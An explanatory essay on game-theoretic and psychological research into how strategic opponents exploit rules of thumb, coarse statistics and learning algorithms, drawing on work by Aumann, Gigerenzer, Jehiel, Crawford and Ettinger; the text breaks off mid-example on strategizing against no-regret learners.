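# How strategic opponents exploit inconsistencies in individual and group judgement

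## What does it mean to be rational only relative to typical behaviour?

People can judge and choose well in the situations they usually meet and still lose to someone who picks the situation. Most of the theory about this comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and from decision theory, the study of what conditions a single person's choices must meet to be rational. Psychologists have added decades of experiments on how people actually judge.

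A wholesaler, for example, might give thirty days' credit to any customer who has paid the last ten invoices on time. If she earns £100 on each order that a customer pays for and loses £2,000 on each unpaid one, the rule makes money as long as fewer than one order in 21 goes unpaid. If only one in a hundred does, she makes an average of £79 an order. Then a man who has learned the rule pays ten small invoices on time, places a very large eleventh order and disappears with the goods. The £79 average was correct for her existing customers but didn't apply to him.

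### Playing against someone who knows the habit

The man is a *strategic opponent*, someone who knows or learns how a person decides and chooses actions, offers or questions to profit from it. He *exploits* the wholesaler, which means that he gains from how she decides and leaves her worse off than if she had decided better. Losing her stock in a flood would not be exploitation, because nobody would be using her way of deciding to profit at her expense.

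Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, study a game in which a poacher picks one of several sites to hunt rhino and a ranger picks one to guard. If they pick the same site, the poacher loses 1 and the ranger gains 1. If they don't, the poacher gains the probability that a rhino is at his site, and the ranger loses the same amount. One side's gain always equals the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum game*. Suppose there are three sites, with a rhino certain to be at A, another certain to be at B, and a 50% chance of one at C.

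A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other side does. If the ranger always guards A, the poacher's best response is B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by switching alone. Here both sides have to randomise, because whoever is predictable loses. The ranger guards A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time. The poacher goes to A and B 30% of the time each and to C 40% of the time, even though C is the poorest site. He averages 0.2 a round. Because the game is zero-sum, his equilibrium strategy guarantees him at least that average whatever the ranger does. Game theorists call this figure the value of the game.

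People mostly don't play this way. Liu and Halpern had people play the poacher for 100 rounds on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most of them tended towards "probability matching", which means visiting each site in proportion to the chance of a rhino there. In the three-site game that comes to 40%, 40% and 20%. The poacher's average winnings per round then work out like this:

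| Poacher's habit | Ranger picks a site at random | Ranger plays the equilibrium | Ranger knows the habit and responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (30/30/40) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability matching (40/40/20) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Always site A | 0.33 | 0.20 | −1.00 |

Probability matching wins the poacher more than equilibrium play does against a ranger who wanders about, and just as much against a ranger who plays the equilibrium. He loses half his winnings only when the ranger has worked out what he does. So it is hard to call the habit good or bad without knowing the opponent. Liu and Halpern themselves defend it because, in their simulations, players with limited memory often did better when they matched probabilities and gave extra weight to being caught.

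Always going to A can be a bad strategy against some rangers, but it is consistent. Choices or judgements are *inconsistent* when they cannot all follow from one stable ranking or one set of probabilities. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea is inconsistent, and so is someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60%. The first person violates transitivity, one of the standard axioms of rational preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that these axioms cover preferences held at a single moment, which experimenters have not always taken into account. A person who chose tea in March and coffee in June may have changed their mind.

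### Aumann's rules and acts

The game theorist Robert Aumann calls the wholesaler's kind of good sense "rule rationality", as opposed to "act rationality". In *Rule Rationality* (2017), he defines an act-rational person as one who chooses the best act in each situation, and a rule-rational person as one who follows, in each *kind* of situation, the rule that is best on the whole. He had already drawn the distinction in a survey of the mid-1990s and devoted a paper to it, *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality*, in 2008.

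If situation *s* occurs with frequency *p(s)* and rule *r* yields payoff *u(r, s)* there, rule rationality means choosing the *r* that maximises the sum of *p(s)·u(r, s)* over all situations. This differs from act rationality only because people can follow a limited set of rules. If they could follow any rule, the best one would be "work out the best act every time" and the distinction would vanish. In practice, working out the best act takes effort, and many situations with different payoffs look alike to the person in them.

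Most of Aumann's examples come from a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. He fastens his seat belt even to drive round the block at 10 km/h, because deciding each time whether the trip justifies it would take longer than the trip. His colleague Reinhard Selten carried an umbrella in the Negev desert in summer because he had got into the habit in Germany. Around 1985, the entomologist Andreas Bertsch released young bees onto a field of artificial flowers where only the blue ones gave nectar. After a few weeks he switched the nectar to the yellow ones, but the bees kept visiting the blue ones until they starved. Aumann's explanation is that bees can learn which flowers give nectar only early in life, which is enough in a meadow, where flowers that gave nectar last week keep giving it. Bertsch never published the experiment, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

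The human example has much more research behind it. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first ran around 1980, two strangers in separate rooms have 100 marks to divide. One proposes a split, the other can only accept or refuse, and after a refusal neither gets anything. Most proposers offered a 65/35 split or better. When they offered 80/20, the other player usually refused, and so walked away from 20 marks. Aumann puts this down to a rule against letting people push you around, which pride and anger enforce. In ordinary life it pays, because word gets round about people who accept bad deals. In Güth's laboratory nobody would ever find out. (A rule that others can see may even pay in the single case, as Heller and Winter (2016), in *Rule rationality*, show with a model in which opponents observe each other's rules.)

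Aumann is describing behaviour here and explicitly not recommending it. Asked what the student should do, he says: take the 20 marks.

His thesis has hardly changed since. *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) claims that everyday rules of thumb serve people well most of the time but can fail them in "exceptional or contrived scenarios", because evolution shaped those rules on common cases. Aumann (2025) repeats the claim in nearly the same words in *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*. In his examples, researchers contrived the scenarios to learn something and had no interest in the bees' nectar or the students' marks. A swindler also contrives scenarios, but he does it for money and will do it again if it works.

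Contrived situations don't have to be set up by people. Aumann's further examples include bees and orchids. Some orchids grow flowers that look and smell like a female bee, and a male that tries to mate with one gets nothing and carries off the pollen. Presumably the male's rule survives because real females are common enough for it to benefit him on average. As in the wholesaler's case, the rule can tolerate a certain rate of deception. But Aumann's theory doesn't include anything that would hold the rate down once the deceiver can choose it.

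### Heuristics and the places where they work

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd and their colleagues reached a similar view by studying heuristics, which are strategies that ignore some of the available information to decide faster, with less effort or sometimes more accurately. *The Ecological Rationality of Situations* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2020) describes behaviour as a function of a person's "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics and their environment. A heuristic is "ecologically rational" to the degree that it fits its environment. Todd and Gigerenzer use Herbert Simon's image of a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the environment as the other.

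"Take-the-best" is a heuristic for comparing two options, such as judging which of two cities is larger. A person using it goes through the clues from the most to the least informative and decides based on the first one that separates the options. Gigerenzer (2024) reports in *The rationality wars* that if the importance of the clues falls off exponentially, no linear model that weighs all of them together can predict better. There is no such result for cases where many clues matter about equally.

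Aumann uses the best act as his standard and accepts that rules sometimes fail to produce it. Gigerenzer goes further, arguing that in most important decisions nobody can list the possible outcomes, so there is no best act, and that rationality means functioning well in the world, not being consistent with oneself. Despite this disagreement, both judge a rule by how well it works across the situations where people normally use it.

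The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected in 2003 that simple rules would fail wherever other people respond to them, as in catching a liar rather than a ball. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, answer him with a computer tournament run by Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig in 2020. Ten strategies played one another in randomly drawn one-shot games across 969 settings, which differed in the number of available actions, how far the players' interests conflicted and how many of the payoffs the players could see. One of the simplest strategies, "Level-1", picks the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent chose at random. It beat the Nash equilibrium strategy on all three measures, including one that scored each strategy against whichever of the ten opponents was worst for it.

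That is strong evidence against the idea that heuristics fail as soon as there is competition, but it doesn't quite cover the liar. The players' interests in the tournament never conflicted completely. In the most hostile setting, the correlation between their payoffs was −0.5, whereas it is −1 in zero-sum games, where the equilibrium strategy carries its guarantee. More importantly, every score was an average over randomly drawn games. The worst opponent could be very bad for Level-1, but he could not seek out the particular games in which Level-1 does badly. The ranger and poacher are playing one of those games. A Level-1 poacher goes to A or B, and if he always breaks the tie the same way, he is in the bottom row of the table and loses 1 every round to a ranger who has noticed.

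### When someone else picks the situations

Aumann and the ecological school claim that a simple rule can do well, even as well as any rule could, over the mix of situations in which people normally use it. Neither claim covers a mix that somebody else has picked. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist on the more pessimistic side of the same debate, makes this limit explicit in *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (Quillette, 2021). He calls an environment benign for quick intuitive judgement only if it offers useful cues *and* contains nobody who will adjust their behaviour to exploit the people relying on them. It can turn hostile without any change in the person, once others recognise the cues and arrange them to their own advantage. His example is the extended warranty on a $150 gadget.

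The *natural distribution* is the mix of situations or questions a person normally meets. The *induced distribution* is the mix they meet when a strategic opponent chooses it. A track record measures performance on the natural distribution. How well it predicts performance on the induced distribution depends on how far the opponent can shift the mix. If the opponent can make each situation at most ten times as common as it naturally is, they can raise a 1% error rate to at most 10%. If the opponent can choose freely and there is even one situation the person gets wrong, they can raise it to 100%.

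Different opponents could exploit the wholesaler by controlling different things: which situation she faces, what she has seen before, or the order in which offers come. In the first case, her expectations are right only on average. She knows that customers pay for 99% of orders, but she lumps large orders with small ones, so an opponent can place the kind of order for which the average is wrong. In the second, she learns from a history that the opponent shapes. Ten paid invoices are evidence of honesty when they come from ordinary customers, but the man in the story created that record deliberately. In the third, her own choices contradict one another. If she would pay a little to swap tea for juice, juice for coffee and coffee for tea, a trader can offer her these swaps in turn and collect a fee each time. This scheme is called a money pump. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched over 100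 studies of such circular preferences and found no evidence that any had led to a money pump.

### One per cent, a hundred times

Suppose a judge, meaning anyone whose verdict decides something, gives the wrong answer to 1% of the questions that naturally come up. An opponent draws 100 candidate questions independently from the same pool. He can recognise those the judge would get wrong, and he needs only one such question.

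Each candidate question has a 0.99 chance of being useless to the opponent, so the chance that all hundred are useless is 0.99^100, or about 37%. He therefore finds at least one usable question about 63% of the time. If he asks a usable question whenever he finds one, and any candidate when he doesn't, a judge who is right 99% of the time on ordinary questions is right about 37% of the time against him, even though the judge's ability hasn't changed.

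With 300 candidates the opponent's chance rises to 95%. Cutting the judge's error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance with 100 candidates to about 10%, but an opponent who draws 1,000 is back at 63%. For an error rate *ε* and *n* candidates, the probability is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*. When *ε* is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−*εn*), so it depends mainly on the product *εn*. An opponent may easily draw ten times as many questions, and it is rarely easy to offset that by making a person ten times more accurate.

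The calculation assumes that the judge's errors on the hundred candidate questions are independent and that the opponent can recognise an error. If the questions are similar, the errors will cluster, and if all hundred are copies of one question, the opponent's chance of finding an error falls back to 1%. Recognising errors is probably the harder requirement, but the opponent needn't be very good at it. Suppose he flags 90% of the questions the judge would get wrong and 5% of those the judge would get right. If he asks only flagged questions, the judge will get about 15% of them wrong, fifteen times the rate the track record would suggest.

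## How can expectations that are right on average be exploited?

The wholesaler who expects payment on 99% of her orders can be exactly right and still lose money on one kind of order. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 orders are small and customers pay for all of them, while 50 are large and customers pay for only 40. That makes 990 paid orders in 1,000. If she keeps a single tally for all orders, she expects payment on 99% of the large ones too, when the true figure is 80%. Another ten years of the same bookkeeping wouldn't correct this, because the tally would still show 99%.

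A *coarse reasoner* is a player who knows how others behave on average over a class of situations but not in each situation. The economist Philippe Jehiel has worked out what happens when such players face each other and when they face opponents who reason more precisely.

### Analogy classes

Jehiel's *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* describes a coarse reasoner who groups the occasions on which another player may have to act into "analogy classes", such as "any order from any customer". Each occasion is defined by who is acting, what that person privately knows or wants, and what has happened in the game so far. The reasoner knows only how often people take each action across the class as a whole. He expects those same frequencies on every occasion in the class and chooses his best response to them.

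His expectation must match what people really do, taken over the whole class. Jehiel calls this requirement consistency. Let *α* be an analogy class and *c* an occasion in it. *P(c)* is the probability that play reaches *c*, and *σ(c)* is the probability that the person acting there takes a given action. The expected probability of that action is then

*β(α)* = Σ *P(c)·σ(c)* / Σ *P(c)*,

with both sums running over all the occasions in the class. In words, it is the average of what people do on each occasion, weighted by how often the occasion comes up. For the wholesaler this is (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.99.

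In an *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, every player best-responds to expectations of this kind, and the resulting play makes those expectations correct. If each class contains only one occasion, the result is an ordinary equilibrium (strictly, Reinhard Selten's version, which allows for small mistakes), so a coarse reasoner's only error is grouping several occasions into one class.

Common occasions carry most of the weight in the formula's average, so he expects people to behave on rare occasions much as they do on common ones. This leaves him vulnerable to someone who behaves differently only on a rare and valuable occasion, because that hardly changes the average.

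The weights also depend on what the player himself does. In one of Jehiel's examples, a player goes left or right, and an opponent sees his move before choosing left or right herself. Suppose we add stakes to this example, so that he pays 40p to play each round and wins £1 if the two choices match. She always picks the other side. If he always went left, his tally of her moves would show her always going right, so he would switch to right. His behaviour is stable only if he goes left at random half the time, and then his tally shows her going left half the time too. He concludes that a round is worth 50p, so he pays 40p for it and never wins. The tally is accurate, but it leaves out what he did before each of her moves.

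Anybody who played this ten times would surely notice, but Jehiel mostly has in mind newcomers who each play once and rely on statistics from earlier play, as a new employee relies on the firm's default rate. The classes may be coarse because nobody passes on more detailed statistics, because they reflect what people find salient, or because people simplify the data themselves to have less to learn.

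Jehiel, Steffen Huck and Tom Rutter tested this in a simple laboratory experiment. Their subjects played two different games equally often. Some received feedback about the other side's past choices separately for each game, while others received a single figure for both games combined. The subjects chose much as the theory predicts. In further sessions, the experimenters gave subjects raw records instead, and when these were hard to process, some subjects lumped the two games together.

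The most debatable assumption is that a coarse reasoner expects the same behaviour throughout a class. The wholesaler could know only the 99% figure and still suspect that large orders are riskier. Jehiel argues that uniform behaviour is the simplest theory that fits what she knows, and that for any other theory she would have to draw extra distinctions and do some calculation to check it against the average. This is reasonable if she has no particular grounds for suspicion, but less convincing when she can see what the other person stands to gain.

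### Overlooking what the other side knows

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a related idea, *cursed equilibrium*, in 2005. In their model, players know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number between 0 and 1 measures how cursed a player is. A player at 0 understands the connection completely, while a player at 1 expects the others' average behaviour whatever they know. A player in between mixes these two expectations, and the number is the weight on the average.

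The name comes from the *winner's curse* in auctions. Suppose three oil companies bid for the same drilling rights. Each estimates their value independently, and is equally likely to be £10 million too low, exactly right or £10 million too high. Each bids £2 million less than its estimate, to leave room for a profit. The company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is on average £6.7 million above the true value, so the winner overpays by an average of £4.7 million. A company's estimates are right on average across all the auctions it enters, but too high on average in the ones it wins. A cursed bidder misses this because he doesn't connect his rivals' low bids with their low estimates.

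A betting game that Isabelle Brocas and three colleagues ran in the laboratory isolates the same mistake. There are three equally likely states, and the payoffs if both players bet are as follows:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

If either passes, both get 10. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A.

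When player 1 hears "not C", betting seems to pay him 25 or 5, an average of 15, which is more than the 10 he gets by passing. But in state A, player 2 knows that she would get 0 from a bet, so she passes. Player 1's bet therefore takes effect only in state B, where he gets 5, so he should pass. Player 2 can use the same reasoning. When she hears "not A", she should realise that player 1 will bet only in state C, where she gets 5, so she should pass too. In the sensible equilibrium, no bet ever takes effect. Yet Crawford (2019) reports in *Deceived while Rational?* that about half of the subjects bet.

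A fully cursed player 1 may know exactly how often player 2 bets, but he wrongly thinks she is as likely to bet in state A as in state B.

### Believing what an enemy says

Vincent Crawford, a game theorist, explains the betting differently. In his "level-k" account, people facing a new game start with a naive picture of the other player and then think a few steps ahead. A level-1 player best-responds to the naive picture (the Level-1 strategy in Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's tournament, for example, is the best response to an opponent who acts at random). A level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the betting game, level-1 players would bet in every case except when player 2 hears "A". Brocas and her colleagues found groups of subjects who behaved like levels 1, 2 and 3, and another group who fitted no level.

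For messages, Crawford starts from a different kind of naive behavior, in which senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. He assumes that people first take a message literally, even from an enemy, and only then ask why it was sent. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. In a conventional equilibrium, the Germans would have ignored it, because any message that helped them would have hurt the Allies, who would have stopped sending it. According to Crawford's model, a sophisticated sender can fool even a sophisticated receiver when enough people in both roles are level-k thinkers. The sender picks the message that misleads the most common type of receiver and accepts the less valuable of the two possible wins. That would explain why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais, which was the more valuable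 win. Crawford admits that the real history was much more complicated.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer published in 2010. They modelled it on stock analysts in the dot-com bubble, who rated companies for investors while their banks sought business from those companies. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while the sender did best if the receiver's choice was higher than the true number by *b*, which was 0, 1 or 2. A level-1 sender adds *b* to the true number, a level-1 receiver subtracts *b* from the message, a level-2 sender adds 2*b*, and so on.

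With *b* = 2, equilibrium messages would contain no information and receivers would always choose 3. In fact, senders exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers trusted them more than was in their interest. Crawford argues that this is to be expected if both sides start from honesty and take only a few steps away from it.

A level-k player has false beliefs about other people, which accurate statistics could correct. Crawford offers the model for first encounters, and says that with enough stationary repetition even very simple learners can learn to play an equilibrium. A coarse reasoner already has accurate statistics, so repetition helps him only if it leads him to divide his classes more finely.

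### How a deceiver uses an honest record

These one-shot games can't model the man who pays ten invoices so that he can get away with not paying the eleventh. David Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) address such behaviour in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, which defines deception as choosing actions that lead another person to a false conclusion, in order to take advantage of it. They point out that cursed equilibrium can't produce this kind of deception, because it covers only games in which nobody updates their beliefs as play goes on.

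One example is the belief that people who look you in the eye are honest. Some people like eye contact and always make it. Manipulative people slightly dislike it and avoid it except in "strategic" encounters, where they want something from the listener. Suppose half of all people are manipulative, one encounter in ten is strategic, and listeners do what the speaker wants only if they are at least 80% sure that he isn't manipulative.

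Suppose half of people are manipulative. Across all encounters, non-manipulative people make eye contact every time and manipulative people 10% of the time. A listener who knows only these averages concludes that a person looking her in the eye is non-manipulative with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 91%, so she does as he asks. But she only has a decision to make in strategic encounters, where everyone makes eye contact, so the true probability is 50%.

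Social psychologists call this kind of mistake the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to read people's behaviour as a sign of their character and to give too little weight to their situation. The listener knows that she is in a strategic encounter but doesn't use that fact when she interprets the eye contact.

Unlike Aumann's account, this one limits how often deceivers can strike, because the listener's averages must stay correct. Manipulators can exploit the cue only while they account for a fairly small share of its use. If strategic encounters made up more than a quarter of the total and manipulators made eye contact in all of them, the 91% would fall below 80% and listeners would stop complying.

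The theory also explains why building a reputation can help a player in a zero-sum game. A fully rational player can always secure the value of such a game, so an opponent gains nothing by trying to look harmless first. The opponent can gain from this against a coarse reasoner, and Ettinger and Jehiel think this fits what poker players do. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) also applies the theory to bargaining, where it yields a deceptive tactic that is hard to explain if both sides are fully rational.

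The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter who did something similar with large dinner parties. He advised the first guest against whatever starter they chose and recommended a cheaper one. After showing that he would put the guests' interests above the bill, he recommended the most expensive wine.

### Twenty messages, one of which matters most

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) retell the waiter's story in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* and turn its pattern into a game. The same sender and receiver play together for twenty periods. In each period, the computer draws 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender sees the number and sends the receiver a true or false message about it. The receiver picks any value *a* between 0 and 1 and then learns the true number *s*.

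The receiver earns *w*(1 − (*a* − *s*)²) and a human sender earns *w*(*a* − *s*)², so one side gains whatever the other loses. The weight *w* is 1 in every period except the fifth, where it is 5, or 10 in some sessions. Because errors are squared, a receiver who thinks only of the current period does best by choosing the probability he assigns to the number being 1. The distance between his choice and the message therefore directly measures how likely he thinks a lie is.

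In the baseline sessions, a fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were students. Receivers knew this, and they knew that human senders lied half of the time on average over the twenty periods, but not that these senders profited from misleading them. Each human sender had to lie exactly nine, ten or eleven times, so she could choose when to lie but not how often. Participants in the baseline played the whole game five times, with a new random match each time. Altogether, 417 people, most of them undergraduates in Paris, took part in 23 sessions between 2007 and 2019.

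Now suppose a receiver takes "human senders lie half of the time" to mean that each message from a human has a 50% chance of being a lie. Before the first message, he gives a 20% chance that the sender is a machine. After four true messages, that chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)⁴) = 0.8 by Bayes's rule. A machine would certainly tell the truth next, and he thinks a human would do so half of the time, so he expects the next message to be true with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

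| True messages so far | Probability that the sender is a machine | Trust in the next message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The receiver's trust is highest in the fifth period, when the message is worth five times as much as usual. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, an earlier version of the paper, calculate what a sender can earn from this. If she tells the truth four times and then lies, she earns 0.4² + (1/3)² + (1/4)² + (1/6)² = 0.36 in the first four periods and 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 in the fifth, or 4.41 in total. If she lies straight away, she earns 0.6² = 0.36 in the first period, but the receiver then knows that she is human and chooses 0.5 from then on. This gives her 0.25 in each of the next three periods and 1.25 in the fifth, for a total of 2.36.

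In the baseline, 28% of human senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth. They averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who first lied earlier. The experimenters had multiplied all payoffs by 100.

A receiver who had just seen four true messages was slightly more likely to be facing one of these deceivers than a machine. The deceivers were 28% of the human senders, and humans were 80% of all senders, so deceivers made up 22.4% of the total and machines 20%. The receiver should have put the chance of a lie at about 0.5. On average, receivers put it a little below 0.3, almost the same as in the period before.

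The average includes two groups that behaved differently. Among the receivers who had seen no lie by then, 57% became more trusting or stayed equally trusting from each period to the next through the fifth, as a coarse reasoner would. Another 24% became more trusting for four periods, then turned cautious in the fifth. Over the five periods, the cautious receivers had an expected 695 points and the trusting ones 615. The trusting receivers would have done better to ignore every message and choose 0.5 each time, which would have earned them 675.

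### What fully informed players would do

Ettinger and Jehiel compare their results with the *sequential equilibrium*, the standard solution for games that unfold in stages and in which players have private information. In this equilibrium, receivers know how likely a lie is at each point in the game, so they can't be fooled on average. If every human sender waited until the fifth period to tell her first lie, receivers would believe the first four messages completely and mostly disbelieve the fifth. A deceiver would then earn only 0.2 over the five periods, while a sender who lied at once would earn 3. Deceivers therefore have to be rare enough to earn exactly as much as senders who lie earlier, which in the baseline game means 14% of human senders. Receivers' estimate of the chance of a lie should fall to 0.08 by the fourth period and then jump to 0.35 in the fifth.

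The alternative is a version of Jehiel's equilibrium in which three quarters of the players in each role are coarse and one quarter are rational. Coarse senders don't see that their messages affect what receivers do later, and so they lie at random half of the time. Rational senders always deceive. Here is how often human senders told four truths and then lied in the fifth period:

| Sessions | Observed | Sequential equilibrium | Three quarters coarse |
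|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28% | 14% | 27% |
| 10% machines instead of 20% | 25% | 7.5% | 27% |
| Fifth period has weight 10 | 19% | 18% | 27% |
| Receivers know senders' payoffs | 19% | 14% | 27% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 5% | 14% | 27% |

The match in the baseline is a weak test, because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the one-quarter share to fit it. Two other results are more convincing. Roughly the same share of receivers turned cautious in the fifth period, and halving the number of machines barely changed the rate, which should have fallen by almost half in the sequential equilibrium.

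The sessions with weight 10 are harder to interpret. The observed deception rate of 19% is almost exactly what the sequential equilibrium predicts for those sessions, and well below 27%. Ettinger and Jehiel correctly stress that the sequential equilibrium predicts more deception when the prize is larger, whereas deception became less common. They suggest that a very heavily weighted fifth period attracts attention. Slightly more receivers were cautious in those sessions (30%), and senders may have anticipated this.

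Neither theory explains the 5%. In the sequential equilibrium, the last fifteen periods don't affect the first five, so removing them should change nothing. The coarse model also predicts about as many deceivers as before, but with smaller profits. Senders in the short game seem to have behaved more as if they tossed a coin before each message, which would produce four truths followed by a lie about 3% of the time. Receivers were also warier from the start.

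The reason can't be that senders in the short game, unlike those in the baseline, had no fixed number of lies. In four sessions that Ettinger and Jehiel include only in the earlier version, senders played the full twenty periods with no limit on their lies, and 28% of them still used the deceptive tactic. Whether the game goes on after the big lie seems to matter far more than either theory predicts. Ettinger and Jehiel wonder whether people reason differently in a simpler game or whether the fifth period stands out more when it is also the last, but they say they have no good explanation.

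Another weakness is that the instructions gave receivers the average that a coarse reasoner is supposed to rely on, but left out when the lies tended to come. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people apply an overall rate to a special occasion when that is the rate they have, but weaker evidence that they would have reduced a full record to that rate by themselves.

### How quickly receivers caught on

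Receivers in the baseline didn't improve overall. The share who grew steadily more trusting was 56% in the first two rounds and 56% in the last. But being deceived made some of them more cautious. In rounds four and five, 74% of those who had never met a deceiver still grew steadily more trusting, and only 3% turned cautious in the fifth period. Among those who had already been deceived at least once, 48% still grew steadily more trusting and 30% turned cautious.

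They learned much faster when they knew from the start that human senders gained from their mistakes. In those sessions, 60% of earlier victims were cautious in the last two rounds and only 13% remained trusting, although these figures rest on few observations. As a result, the deceptive tactic lost its advantage. It earned senders 375 and 386 points in the first two rounds, against 298 and 257 for other tactics, but the difference was not significant from the third round on.

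Knowing the sender's motive didn't protect people the first time, but it helped them understand afterwards what had happened. Ettinger and Jehiel still expect this kind of deception to survive outside the laboratory, where newcomers keep replacing experienced people and often arrive knowing the overall averages but not the trick.

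## Can an opponent steer someone who learns from experience?

Some receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment grew more cautious after a sender deceived them, so experience can protect people, but it protects them less against an opponent who knows how they learn. Economists and computer scientists have mostly studied this problem with learning algorithms, because they can write down exactly how an algorithm uses past experience. Psychologists and biologists have tried similar attacks on people.

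The problem is easy to see in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The learner wins £1 if the sides match and loses £1 if they don't. The value of this game is zero, and he can secure it on average by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

Suppose he instead keeps a tally of his opponent's choices and shows whichever side she has shown more often, or heads if the tally is level. She can keep the same tally, so she always knows what he will do. In the first round he shows heads and she shows tails. Tails now leads, so he shows tails and she shows heads, which levels the tally again. This pattern repeats, and after 100 rounds he has lost £100, although she has shown exactly 50 heads and 50 tails.

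Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this rule "follow the leader" and notes that it is optimal if every round's payoffs come independently from the same distribution. But it can lose every round if an opponent picks the payoffs.

### Regret

*Regret* measures how much a learner has missed by not sticking to one action. Let *u_i(a)* be what action *a* would have paid in round *i*, and let *a_i* be the action he really took. After *n* rounds, his regret per round is

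(1/*n*) × [max over *a* of Σ *u_i(a)* − Σ *u_i(a_i)*].

In the example, the learner would have broken even by always showing heads or always showing tails. He lost £1 a round instead, so his regret is £1 a round.

A *no-regret learner* gets a long-run average payoff at least as high as the best single fixed action would have got against the opponent's actual past play. No predictable rule can guarantee this. An opponent who knows which action is coming can give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then gets 0 in every round, while with two or more actions available, at least one fixed action would have averaged 1/2 or more.

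The learner therefore has to randomise, often with a method called exponential weights. He gives each action a weight, raises it whenever the action would have done well, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the weights start at 1 and double with every win, and heads would have won three times and tails twice, the weights are 8 and 4 and he shows heads with probability two thirds. In a long game he would use a multiplier much closer to 1, so that a small lead hardly affects his next choice and the opponent can infer little about it from past wins.

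Hartline gives an upper limit of 2*h*√(ln *k*/*n*) on the expected regret per round, where *h* is the range of the payoffs, *k* is the number of actions and *n* is the number of rounds. In matching pennies *h* is £2 and *k* is 2, so the limit is about 33p a round over 100 rounds and 3p over 10,000.

A learner who does as well in the long run as his best fixed action is safe in zero-sum games. His opponent's past choices amount to some mix of her actions, and against any mix at least one fixed action earns him the value of the game or more. She therefore can't hold his long-run average below that value, even if she knows his algorithm. A poacher who learned this way would average at least 0.2 in the long run against even the most attentive ranger.

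### What the benchmark leaves out

Regret compares what a learner earned with what another action would have earned if the opponent had made the same choices. But the opponent might have chosen differently if the learner had behaved differently.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get 30 cents each if both cooperate and 10 cents each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 cents and the other gets nothing. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. If the learner always defects, he gets 50 cents in the first round and 10 cents in every later round. The opponent has then cooperated once and defected ever since, and no fixed action would have earned the learner more against those moves, so his regret is zero. Yet if he had always cooperated, the opponent would have too,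 and he would have earned 30 cents a round.

Here the learner only misses a gain, but in an auction a seller can profit from the same gap. Mark Braverman and three colleagues showed this in 2018 for buyers who use *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely pick an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. Exponential weights and several other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. As Durmann and Kleber (2026) explain in *Mean-based algorithms*, the seller starts with low prices, which give aggressive bidding an excellent record, and then raises them. The buyer keeps bidding aggressively because the average payoff still looks good. Like the man with ten paid invoices, the seller gives up money early to build a record that misleads someone later.

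### Committing first and changing course later

In other games, how much an opponent can gain depends on her *Stackelberg value*, the payoff she gets by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player choose his best response. Her Stackelberg value is never less than her payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often more. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that she can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided that he has no action he could give up without loss whatever she does.

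The opponent plays the strategy she would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the response she wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers his expected payoff by at least a fixed amount. If she keeps playing this strategy, the share of rounds in which he responds differently must shrink to zero, because his regret per round must do so.

Against some learners she can do better still by changing her behaviour halfway. In Deng and colleagues' example, the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives her payoff first and his second:

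| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.01 stands for a small positive number that they let shrink as the game gets longer.)

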